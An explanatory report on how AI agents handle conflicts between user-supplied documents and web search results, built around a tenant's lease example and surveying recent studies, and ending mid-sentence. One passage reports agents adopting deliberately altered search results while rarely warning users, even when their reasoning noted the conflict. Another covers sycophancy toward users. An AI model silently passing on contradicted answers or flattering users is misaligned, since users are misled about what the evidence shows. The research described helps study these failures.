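# Grounding and Source Fidelity When AI Agents Combine User Documents with Live Web Search

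## What does it mean for an answer to be grounded in supplied documents?

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to write text in reply to text. What the model learned in training, called its model memory, lets it state many things without consulting a source. Model memory is little help with a private contract, a company's internal report or last week's meeting notes, so people give the assistant those documents to work from. The files, notes and links that a user provides are the supplied documents. Grounding means basing the statements in an answer on identified source material, so that a reader can trace a sentence back to the passage that supports it.

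Suppose a tenant uploads a lease that requires 60 days' notice before moving out and asks the assistant how much notice to give. Many websites list 30 days, the usual period, and local law may limit what a landlord can put in a lease. An assistant that can also search the web can therefore give a different answer from one that has only the lease, and it is not obvious in advance which answer will be better.

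### From file to answer

A model writes an answer from its context, which is the text the system gives it: the question, any standing instructions, the conversation so far and the source material. A ten-page lease may go into the context whole, but with a larger collection the system has to choose what to include. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* describes a common preparation, in which the system automatically cuts each uploaded file into chunks, embeds them and indexes them. Embedding a chunk means computing a list of numbers for it, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system also embeds the question and looks for the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's.

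That is semantic search, and it can find a clause about "intent to vacate" for a tenant who asked about moving out. It is less dependable with exact strings such as a clause number, which keyword search handles well. The tool described in OpenAI's *File search* uses both. When the model decides to call it, the tool retrieves passages from the uploaded files, and the response cites those files. The developer can cap the number of passages, which saves time and money but, OpenAI warns, may make the answers worse. For example, if one clause of a lease sets the 60 days and another clause twelve pages later puts a condition on them, a search that returns only the first can lead the model to misreport the lease, even if its answer agrees with everything in the context.

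In Gemini Notebook, a document assistant formerly called NotebookLM, the user picks which sources the model should use, and the answer cites quotations from them. Clicking a citation opens the quoted passage in the document. Google's help page *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* says that chat responses "only use data from your sources", although it also describes newer features that can search the web.

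### What web search adds

An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, reads the result and decides what to do next. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes this loop for an agent that can search. The model decides from the prompt whether to search and, if so, writes a query. The system runs the query and returns the results to the model. Text returned this way is called a tool return. The model may search several more times before it writes a final answer with citations. According to Anthropic, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. With basic search, every result goes into the model's context, though much of it may be irrelevant to the question. In newer versions, the model can first write and run code to filter the results.

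Research agents do the same on a larger scale. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, divide their work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. They contrast this with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches passages from a collection and the model passively takes what it gets. Their notation brings out something easy to miss. For each subgoal *s* in a plan *P*, the agent produces a set of queries

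*Q* = *M*(*P*, *s*, *E*),

where *M* is the model that writes the queries and *E* is the evidence gathered so far. What the agent has already read is an input to its next search. If the tenant's agent happens on a page about 30-day notice, its next query may be for a 30-day notice letter, and more pages of the same sort will come back.

The search results also go into the same context as the lease. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for factual writing, includes a search test in which the system appends whatever the search engine returns to the model's context. Products now combine web search with user documents. In Google's *Try notebooks in Gemini to easily keep track of projects*, for example, the user's chosen sources work alongside web search. If the user uploads a lease, the model writes from a single text that contains a contract, a property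 website and perhaps a statute. Search results carry labels, such as the page's title and address, which a model can use to keep the sources apart, but it can also write an answer without using them.

### Where an answer can come from

Any statement in the answer can now come from the supplied documents, web pages or the model's memory. Cheng and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the sources provided context, external search and internal parameters. They test the three separately, but observe that practical work, such as analyzing a financial report, typically needs both the given material and outside knowledge.

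It can be hard to tell where an assistant's answer came from. If the assistant tells the tenant that 30 days is usual, the figure may come from a page the agent has just read or from similar pages in its training data. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model relied on that document. A model may write "30 days" from memory and then attach a page that happens to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The tenant who follows the link can confirm that the page supports the figure, but not that the model got the figure from it. Support is often all a reader needs, but a model that answers from memory might have written the same thing for a lease with a quite different clause.

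Users can try to rule out two of the origins, the web and the model's memory, by telling the model not to use them. One prompt in the FACTS tests reads "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context", and also rules out outside knowledge and sources. For the tenant, such an instruction would exclude the property website and whatever the model remembers about notice periods, but also the statute.

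### Fidelity and accuracy

Source fidelity, or faithfulness, is how closely an answer matches the content of the supplied documents, without additions, changes, or omissions that mislead. It differs from factual accuracy, which is whether a statement is true, regardless of what the documents say.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a passage *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The reader may make inferences. For example, if a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, the reader can conclude that, according to the paragraph, he was 25 when the album came out. The statement is also read in the context of the conversation, so a bare "60 days" in reply to the tenant counts as a full sentence about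 notice before moving out. The test does not check whether *P* is correct, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other measures, such as one of source quality.

An answer can therefore be faithful to its source and still be false. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) defines a summary as faithful if and only if it is consistent with its source, whether or not the source is factual. Suppose the tenant's lease requires 60 days' notice, but local law makes that clause void and sets the period at 30 days. "You must give 60 days' notice" would be faithful to the lease but wrong. The correct answer, "You only need to give 30 days," would not be faithful to the lease.

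Researchers have disagreed for some time about whether a summary may include true statements that its source lacks. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used "hallucination" for any content that the document does not support. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent the document's own material, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. One computer-written summary in their paper correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although the news article never gives the year. They called this a factual hallucination and considered it acceptable if it improved the summary, but they acknowledged that the field had no consensus. Their view is easy to accept for a news summary but harder to accept for an answer about a lease, because the person asking is likely to mistake an unmarked addition for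 a term of the contract.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the difference down as two rules. Let *R* be a reference text, and treat the answer as a set of claims *c*. The faithfulness rule flags the answer if

*R* ⊭ *c* for at least one claim,

meaning that *R* does not give sufficient evidence for it. The factual-correctness rule flags the answer only if, for at least one claim,

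*R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is a specific factual claim and is untrue,

where *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that *R* contradicts the claim. The rules part ways over an answer that is correct and adds a true detail missing from *R*: the faithfulness rule flags it and the factual-correctness rule lets it through. Valjakka and colleagues wrote these rules for general-knowledge questions with short reference answers. There it makes sense to count any contradiction of *R* as a factual error, since *R* is supposed to be right. Nobody can suppose that of a lease. It is the final word on what the lease says, and it may be mistaken about what the tenant owes.

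*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a related scheme that includes a category for statements that need outside knowledge. It separates sentences that the document supports, explicitly or by implication, from those that contradict it and those that are fabricated. Between support and fabrication is a class called Out-Dependent, for sentences that the document alone does not imply but that follow from the document and outside knowledge together. In the paper's example, an article reports that Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament, which a reader can confirm only by knowing something about golf. The scheme assumes that the document and outside knowledge do not contradict each other. The tenant's problem arises when that assumption fails, because the lease requires 60 days and a statute may forbid that requirement.

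These tests also miss omissions because they check only the sentences or claims an answer contains. If a lease requires written notice 60 days ahead and the tenant asks how much notice to give, "your lease requires written notice" passes all of them but leaves out the 60 days. *Orbit AI* (2026) describes a related case, in which a response that acknowledges missing evidence can be faithful but still incorrect if the question was answerable.

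### The tenant's two questions

A tenant who asks "How much notice do I have to give?" may be asking about the notice period in their lease or about what they are required to do, and may not have noticed that these are different questions.

If the tenant wants to know what the lease says, the answer is 60 days, with a citation to the clause, and a web search can't add anything. Anthropic lists analysis of content already in the conversation among the requests its model answers without searching. An agent that searches anyway will find pages like Apartment List's *How Much Notice Do I Need to Give Before Moving Out?*, which gives 30 days as the standard but adds that a lease or state law might require 60 or even 90, and tells readers to check the lease first. It will also find pages like *Do I Have To Give My Landlord Notice That I Am Moving?*, from UNL Student Legal Services at a Nebraska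 university, which says at least 30 days in most cases.

Still, an agent that repeats the headline figure without the caveat will tell the tenant 30 days. This is displacement, in which an answer from the web replaces one found in the supplied documents. "You should give 30 to 60 days' notice" is source blending, in which the agent merges statements from different sources without saying that they differ or where each came from. Either answer could cost the tenant money because, according to the Nebraska page, a tenant who fails to give proper notice may owe another month's rent.

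"What must I do?" is also a question about the law, so web search is useful for answering it. The Code of Virginia, in *§ 55.1-1253. Periodic tenancy; holdover remedies*, requires 30 days' notice to end a month-to-month tenancy "unless the rental agreement provides for a different notice period", so it allows a 60-day clause. Under the Florida Statutes' *Termination of tenancy with specific duration* (2025), a fixed-term lease may not require more than 60 days' notice, so the tenant's clause is exactly at the limit. The clause must also require the landlord to give notice if the lease will not be renewed. The law can also change. The British government's guide *If your tenant wants to leave* says that landlords cannot ask for more than two months' notice under private renting rules that apply from 1 May 2026. An older lease or web page would not reflect that.

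In the District of Columbia, a tenant has to read the lease and the law together. Once the signed term has ended, the Code of the District of Columbia, in *§ 42–3505.54. Notice of tenant's intent to vacate*, bars a landlord from requiring more than 30 days' notice unless the lease also promises written notice of any rent increase, with a notice period at least 15 days longer than the tenant's. A lease that requires 60 days' notice from the tenant must therefore promise at least 75 days' written notice of a rent increase.

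For a tenant leaving at the end of the initial term, however, *§ 42–3505.53. Notice of tenant's intent to vacate* in the same code voids a demand for more than 30 days' notice unless the lease states two things: that the demand lapses when the initial term ends, and that afterwards, unless the tenant agrees to another kind of renewal, the tenant may leave on 30 days' notice while renting month to month.

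Applying the statute therefore requires checking the lease for clauses that have little to do with moving out. An agent could be wrong if it stopped at the statute's "30 days" or read only the lease's notice clause and answered "60". A good answer would attribute the 60-day figure to the lease, state the legal condition with its section number, and say whether the lease meets it. It would keep the provenance of each part, the record of where the statement came from. Provenance matters because the notice clause could turn out to be void. "You must give 60 days' notice" would then be false, even though "your lease requires 60 days' notice" would still be an accurate report of the document.

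The tenant who gets a less careful answer may have no way of knowing it, which raises three questions. Why can a search that should make an answer more accurate also make it less faithful to the lease? What can a permission prompt, in which the system asks the user before searching, do about that? And how can anyone tell whether a finished answer is faithful to the documents?

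## Which source do models follow when documents and web pages disagree?

An agent that has read a 60-day clause in the lease and a 30-day rule on a website has to handle the difference somehow, even if only by leaving one of them out. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a finding by Yuan and colleagues that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict one another. How the agent should handle a disagreement depends on why the sources disagree.

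### Kinds of disagreement

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) collects 458 questions with about nine Google results for each. Expert annotators read the results and decided how they related to one another. The paper sorts the questions into five groups and describes what a good answer would do in each.

| Relation between the sources | Example | What a good answer does | Questions |
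|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Pages date the *Titanic*'s departure to "April 1912" or "10th April 1912" | Answers directly, without adding doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Whether public transportation is faster than driving depends on the city | Combines the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Pages differ on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Sets out the different views neutrally | 115 |
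| Outdated information | Pages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Gives the most recent figure, and may mention older ones | 62 |
| Misinformation | One page gives the wrong release date for a television season | Disregards the wrong page | 5 |

The counts depend on the questions the researchers chose, so they don't measure how common each kind of conflict is on the web. Cattan and colleagues think misinformation was rare in their sample because search engines rank unreliable pages lower.

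The tenant's problem could fall into several of these groups, depending on which page the search finds. If a page reports that most leases ask for 30 days, it complements the lease, since both statements can be true. If a new statute caps notice at 30 days, the lease is out of date about how much notice the tenant must give. Two lawyers may disagree on their blogs about whether a court would enforce the clause. A page that gives 30 days as the legal maximum is wrong if the state allows more.

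Cattan and colleagues gave five models the questions and the search results, and simply asked them to answer with citations. The models responded in the expected way only 59% to 68% of the time, even though the search results supported more than 90% of their factual sentences. One answer about the television season said that it premiered on April 4, 2017 and "was released on May 30, 2017", with a citation for each date. The second date was wrong, and the model should have dropped one of the pages instead of trying to combine them. A reader who checked the citations would not catch this source blending, because each date had a source.

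Contested questions were the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning enabled, handled 36.2% of them as expected. Its faulty answers presented only one side, or presented several but heavily favored one. It also hedged on questions where the sources agreed or the newest figure was clearly correct.

Telling the models which kind of conflict they faced raised the share of good responses by about 24 points on average, so they can answer appropriately when they know the type of conflict. Having the models identify the conflict themselves in a separate step before answering raised the share by 9 points, and doing both in one pass raised it by 5.5. On contested questions, the two-step method raised Gemini's score from 36.2% to 73.3%, but its score fell slightly where there was no conflict.

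Much of the difficulty is therefore in recognizing the kind of conflict. The best model in the original study identified it correctly for 65.3% of the questions. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reran that model on 406 of those questions in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* and got 61.3%, while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 70.0%.

### What the name of a source does

A model may have learned about the *Titanic* or same-sex marriage in training, which makes it hard to tell how much the source named on a page affects its answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this problem in *Whose Facts Win?* by using 373 fictional people, buildings and companies. They changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a company's headquarters, to something equally plausible. This produced 7,440 pairs of tables that disagree about a single value.

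They then attributed the tables to four types of invented sources: government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users. Thirteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had to choose between the two values. Each pair appeared in both orders, because models tend to favor an answer based on its position.

Call the two tables A and B. Let *C* be the prompt with no sources named, and *C′* the same prompt with table A attributed to source *x* and table B to source *y*. The source preference for that pair is

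*SP* = *P*(A | *C′*) − *P*(A | *C*),

where *P*(A | ·) is the probability that the model gives to the answer from table A, scaled so that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. If a model gives A a probability of 0.50 without sources and 0.62 with them, *SP* is 0.12, and source *x* has helped A more than source *y* has helped B. The subtraction removes any leaning toward A that the model had for other reasons. Averaging over all the pairs gives the model's preference between two types of source. "Preference" here means only this shift in probability.

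All 13 models favored a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked governments first, newspapers second and individuals last, whether those individuals were named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

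Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. Across 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference usually matched their behavior and was stronger, but in 38 it significantly favored the other source. What an assistant says about which sources it trusts therefore doesn't reliably predict which ones it will follow. In another version, the models could reply that the question had no answer. That would have been reasonable, since nothing in the prompt could settle it, but most models seldom did so.

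It isn't clear where a lease would fall in this ranking. A lease is a private contract, probably drafted by a landlord, and it may reach the model as a file with an uninformative name, while the competing page may carry the name of a housing department or a newspaper. If the ranking carries over to real documents, it would help with questions about the law, where the housing department should count for more, but hurt with questions about the clause, on which the lease is the only authority.

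### One lease against many pages

The models' ranking of source types was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency, the source type models favored most, against social media users, the type they favored least. They then gave the social media value extra support in three ways.

- Two different users each supplied the same table, and the prompt showed both copies. Preferences moved by 33.9 percentage points on average, and every model now favored the social media value.
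- The prompt showed the table once, with both users named in its heading. Preferences moved by only 6.2 points, and the models stayed with the government.
- The prompt showed the table twice, both times from the same user. Preferences moved by 30.0 points, and every model again favored the social media value.

The models responded mostly to repeated text and hardly to the number of people behind it. A second copy from the same user had almost as much effect as a second user with their own copy, even though it adds no evidence. Adding a second user but no second copy had little effect.

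This matters a great deal for someone with a single private document, such as a lease in which the notice clause probably occurs once. An agent that runs three searches with five results each can put fifteen web passages next to that clause, and many will give the same 30-day rule, perhaps because their writers copied one another. The first results may also steer later searches toward similar pages. The agreement among those pages is some evidence of what landlords usually ask for, but not of what this lease says, because none of the people who wrote them has seen it.

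The size of the effect in that situation is unknown, because the experiment used exact copies of short tables, whereas websites paraphrase. A reworded rule may influence models less than one repeated word for word. Paraphrases are also harder to remove, though. A system can easily delete identical passages, but Schuster and colleagues point out that real collections are not so simple to clean up, and that removing repeated passages without considering who wrote each one would be inappropriate.

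They tried two remedies. Instructing the models to assess credibility and to ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. They then trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher *t*, supplied the target probabilities, and a second copy with a few trainable parameters added, the student *s*, learned to match them. Each training example paired an ordinary prompt *U* with a prompt *R* that was identical except that one table occurred twice. Training minimized

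*L* = 0.2 × *D*(*t*(*U*) ‖ *s*(*U*)) + 0.8 × *D*(*t*(*U*) ‖ *s*(*R*)),

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on ordinary prompts. The second penalizes the student if repeating a table changes its answer.

The training examples used only newspapers and people as sources, while the tests used only governments and social media users. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repeating an unattributed table from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government over an unnamed source. When the repeated source was social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

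A model can learn to discount repetition, at least in multiple-choice questions about short tables. But the method teaches the model to stick to its existing preferences, whatever they are. A model that already favored a housing department's page over a lease would still favor it after this training.

### When the search result is wrong

The models in those experiments read what the researchers gave them. An agent writes its own queries and can search again if something looks odd, which might make it more careful. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, using 14 models, 418 factual questions and a real search engine.

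Before the results reached the agent, another language model rewrote them to include a wrong answer the researchers had chosen. In the main condition, the wrong answer was plausible because it had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the correct one. For a question about the German chancellor, for example, the altered results named the former chancellor Olaf Scholz.

The paper reports an adoption rate and an override rate. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer used the altered content, out of all runs in which that content appeared in a search result. The override rate is the same share, restricted to questions the model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

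On average, models adopted the wrong answer 68.0% of the time, ranging from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. The mean override rate was 56.4%. Yang and colleagues also ran a subset of the questions on four larger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the wrong answer about half the time, and their override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%.

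A high adoption rate is not in itself a fault, because a model that ignored search results would be useless for questions about recent events. Adoption was higher for facts that change quickly, where a model's memory is more likely to be out of date.

The override rate is harder to excuse because the model had shown it could answer these questions correctly. The rate stayed above 50% even for facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading altered results. Mean adoption fell to 12.6% when the substitute was implausible because it was an unrelated value, such as "11" for the chancellor's name. But "30 days" is a highly plausible wrong answer to the tenant's question.

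The agents almost never told the user that anything was wrong. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with a code executor, a tool that runs programs for the model, and altered the numbers it returned. Across search and code execution, 4.2% of the answers that adopted altered content carried a warning. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in about half of the search runs where it adopted altered content. Excluding that model, the figure was 1.5%.

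In many runs the model had noticed the problem. The reasoning summaries of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mention a conflict in 62.8% of the search runs where it adopted the wrong answer, and none of the corresponding answers passes this on. One of the Qwen models wrote down the correct value in 28.5% of its adopting search runs and still gave the wrong one. A missing warning therefore says little about whether the agent came across contrary evidence. (Instructions to verify conflicting results lowered adoption somewhat.)

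These results come from tests of external text against model memory, not of a supplied document against a web page, and it's hard to say how that difference affects which source a model follows. The lease clause is in the model's context, where the model can quote it, so the model should be less likely to stop following it than a remembered fact. But the model has usually never seen the lease in training and has probably seen many web pages that give 30 days, so its memory agrees with the web. According to earlier work that Schuster and colleagues cite, models tend to favor passages that agree with their memory.

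### Who supplied the claim

Yang and colleagues found that six models favored material from the user only slightly over search results, though one might hope for a stronger preference because the user chose it. They delivered the same altered content to the models in three ways. Mean adoption was 75.4% when it came from the search tool, 77.4% when the user provided it, and 82.7% when it appeared under a heading as retrieved context.

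The comparison is rough because the conditions also differed in whether the model had access to tools and how the exchange was structured. The pattern also doesn't hold for every tool. Models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers that came from the code executor but only 1.8% of the same numbers when the user supplied them. Finally, the model had only one outside source in each condition.

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models multiple-choice questions in common sense and arithmetic, along with a statement from the user, a statement attributed to a document, or both. They estimated how much each statement affected the odds of a right answer. The document had more influence than the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set.

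Post-training, the later training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, strengthened the tendency to favor the document over the user. In the Llama family, the average ratio of the user's influence to the document's fell from 1.19 to 0.85. But the gap nearly closed when the statements were tailored to the question.

If a tenant types "my lease requires 60 days" without uploading the lease, that counts as a user's statement, and a web page that contradicts it counts as a document. These results suggest the model is somewhat more likely to follow the page. Li and colleagues' findings about wrong statements may matter more. Models that had known the right answer kept it only 41% of the time when the user contradicted it, and 31% of the time when a document did.

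More recent models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on questions the models could answer correctly. The user endorsed one wrong answer and an outside source endorsed another. When the models changed their answers, they sided more often with whichever of the two the prompt presented as more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin.

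A lookup tool's result was among the most persuasive sources. Yet most models shifted nearly as far toward an answer when the user only said the tool had returned it. This suggests that how good the evidence sounds matters more than the channel it comes through. If so, a tenant who quotes the clause and gives the clause number may be more likely to persuade the model than one who only mentions the figure.

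Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues found that a less sycophantic model can also be less willing to follow credible outside sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions from a credible outside source were correct, but Opus 5 adopted only 27% of them, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts that told models to resist the user lowered both rates. An assistant that is hard to mislead may also be slow to accept an unusual clause in a lease.

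Timing also matters. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorse a user's counterargument more readily when it comes as a reply to their own answer than when they see both arguments at once and judge between them. Users were more persuasive when they gave detailed reasoning, even when its conclusion was wrong. So if an assistant answers "30 days", the tenant objects, and the assistant switches to "60", the change does not show that it rechecked the lease.

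Sycophancy also varies with the task. In financial tasks done by agents, *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) found only small to modest drops in performance when users contradicted the correct answer. But most of the models failed when information about the user's preferences conflicted with that answer.

### How far authority and labels go

A prestigious name can also move models toward a false claim. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) varied the authority of the source behind a claim, up to the World Health Organization, and measured how far four models changed their stance. On clearly false claims, all four moved further toward the claim as the authority rose, reaching a shift of one to two points on the paper's scale. On claims worded in absolute terms, a more authoritative source instead pushed the models further away.

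*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents also favor some sources over others when choosing among search results, even when the items meet the same requirements. The paper notes that this alone does not prove that the source names cause the preference, since the items may differ in other ways.

A developer might label the lease as trusted and the web pages as untrusted. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on 450 tasks in which an agent chooses its next action, such as which address to send a contract to. They added a statement to the prompt and varied only whether its label called the source trusted or untrusted. When the statement competed with the correct action, switching the label changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases.

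A competing statement from a trusted source lowered the model's support for the correct action by 2.08 on a log-odds scale. When the same statement was labeled untrusted, it still lowered support by 1.10, roughly half as much.

Models may give more weight to dates than to labels. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open-weight models a written summary and a series of measurements that pointed to opposite conclusions. The models followed the more recent source fairly consistently, but they were worse at discounting a source with obvious defects, such as missing values or a note that the data was corrupted. Following the newest source makes sense for exoplanet counts but could give the tenant a wrong answer, because a web page updated last week does not replace a lease signed two years ago.

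### The closest tests of a document against the web

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a model follows an uploaded document or a search result when the two disagree. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, is one of the tests that come close. It includes tasks with attached files and checks the agents' reports against both the attachments and the web. It labels statements as right, wrong, unknown or "conflict". The "conflict" label can flag a disagreement between sources, but it does not by itself show which source the agent followed.

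One experiment by Carletti and colleagues nearly tests this question. The prompt contained observations of a risk level over time, either as numbers or as a summary, and the model had to predict whether the next value would be high or low. The prompt also included a forecast from a simulated external tool, which was always wrong. According to the prompt, the tool had analyzed the same observations, so the model had no reason to think that the tool had more information. When given only the observations, the models were almost always right.

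When the forecast was added after the observations, the Qwen3 and Gemma models often fell to nearly zero accuracy. Their accuracy was substantially higher when the forecast came first. The Llama and Mistral models were much less affected. In a typical session, the user uploads the lease before the search results arrive, which matches the order that lowered accuracy more. However, these were small models making a forced choice about the future, where deferring to a forecasting tool is a more natural mistake than deferring to a property website about what a contract says.

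*DRNOISE* (2026) tests stronger models on 100 tasks that are closer to real research work. An agent can work out each answer by combining several records, none of which states it outright. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certification and delivered every March shipment on time. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that named the wrong supplier, and they changed nothing else.

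Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 26.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 88.7% to 1.0%. Agents often retrieved the truthful records and still gave the false answer. All the documents were in one searchable collection, so the test does not show how a model treats a file the user has singled out. But some leases pose the same kind of problem. In the District of Columbia, finding the tenant's answer requires comparing two clauses of the lease with the statute, while a web page can give "30 days" in a single line.

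## How can web search weaken an answer at each step of the agent's work?

Web search can weaken the answer to the tenant's question even when no web page contradicts the lease. The agent can lose part of what the lease contains at each choice it makes, such as whether to search, what to type and which results to open. Researchers have studied most of these choices, but usually with agents that had a search tool and no document from the user. Some experiments instead gave the model the passage it needed and surrounded that passage with other text. One small experiment gave agents the passage and then let them search.

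### Deciding to search

If the tenant only wants to know what the lease requires, the agent has no reason to search, though searching may do no harm. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The researchers then reran each model, with search turned off, on the prompts where it had searched, and had a judge model (a language model that scores other models' answers) rate both versions. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5. Claude's fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29, although its answers became more complete. The judge's scores are a rough measure, since they came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.

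Search can also make a model less likely to decline questions that have no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, now fairly old, on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it also reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined from 54.7% to 47.7%.

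They did worst on questions that left out something essential, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could be the country or the US state. The share of these questions they declined to answer fell from 27.7% to 22.0%. "How much notice do I have to give?" is also incomplete if the tenant doesn't name a state or say whether the original term has ended. The lease may supply both facts, but a search gives the agent enough material to write an answer without looking for them. Neither study involved user documents.

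### Wording the query

A search query is much shorter than the question behind it. Amani and colleagues also studied conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek that 613 people had donated. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the resulting queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The model has to leave something out, and it may omit a detail the search needs.

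In an example from *Fishing for Answers* (2025), a user who had left a company three years earlier asked whether they could still recover their housing provident fund contributions. The model searched for rules on withdrawal time limits after resignation. The search returned passages about ordinary withdrawals but missed the provisions on recovering contributions from a former employer.

The same could happen to the tenant's question. "Tenant notice to vacate 30 or 60 days" is a sensible query, but it omits the place, the type of tenancy and the landlord's promise about rent increases, which can decide the matter in the District of Columbia. *BOUND* (2026) calls the longer-term version of this problem persistent search drift. Once an agent drops a qualifier, such as the year an award was given, its later searches may build on the omission, even though each query looks reasonable given the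 one before.

The model's own expectations also shape its queries. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined agents working on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which people have marked those that support each answer. It traced where the key information in each query first appeared. In more than half of the queries, that information came from the model's reasoning rather than from anything the agent had retrieved, and the share passed 60% in later rounds.

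An agent that has learned from many rental websites may search for "30-day notice" because it already expects that answer. However, these agents had no document from the user, and a lease in the context might lead them to better searches.

### Reading snippets instead of pages

Search engines return each result with a snippet, which is a short excerpt from the page. The agent can open the page to read more, but often it doesn't. For example, if a snippet of Virginia's 30-day rule stops before the exception for leases that set another period, it will mislead the tenant.

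In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) measured how often models search without opening a page, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own web search, opened no page in 53.6% of the runs in which it searched. In one such run, the prompt asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken the job five months earlier.

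The researchers then gave Luna and six open-weight model setups identical search results. When the model had opened no page, its answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, and the cited page contradicted the answer in 6.4% of cases. When it had opened a page and cited it, those figures fell to 1.3% and 2.3%. Relying on snippets may not account for the whole difference, because the least accurate model, Qwen3-8B, also opened pages least often. Searching still raised accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points compared with not searching.

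A second test is more relevant to supplied documents. Walters and colleagues took 50 outdated claims about athletes and either left the relevant Wikipedia page among the search results or put it directly in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of the 50 claims when it had to find the page, and none when the page was in the prompt. In all 14 failures, it had not opened any page. Putting the page in the prompt also reduced endorsements from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50 for the smaller gpt-oss model, and from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49 for Qwen3-8B.

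So a document already in the context, such as a lease that the system has loaded whole, has a large advantage over one that the agent must find and open. A lease in a searchable file store may lose some of that advantage, because the agent sees only the passages its search returns.

### Accepting a near match

A search engine normally returns its best matches even if none of them answers the question. The tenant's private lease is not on the web, so a web search for what it requires will normally return pages that don't answer the question.

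In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took 557 questions that a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages could answer, and deleted the passages containing the answers. The search tool still returned its usual handful of results. When agents gave a wrong answer, they had copied it from one of the irrelevant passages 65% of the time. Similarly, an agent might apply the notice period for a month-to-month tenancy to a tenant with a fixed term.

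The researchers next had the tool return a short message instead of passages, explaining that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the information. The agents reacted in three ways:

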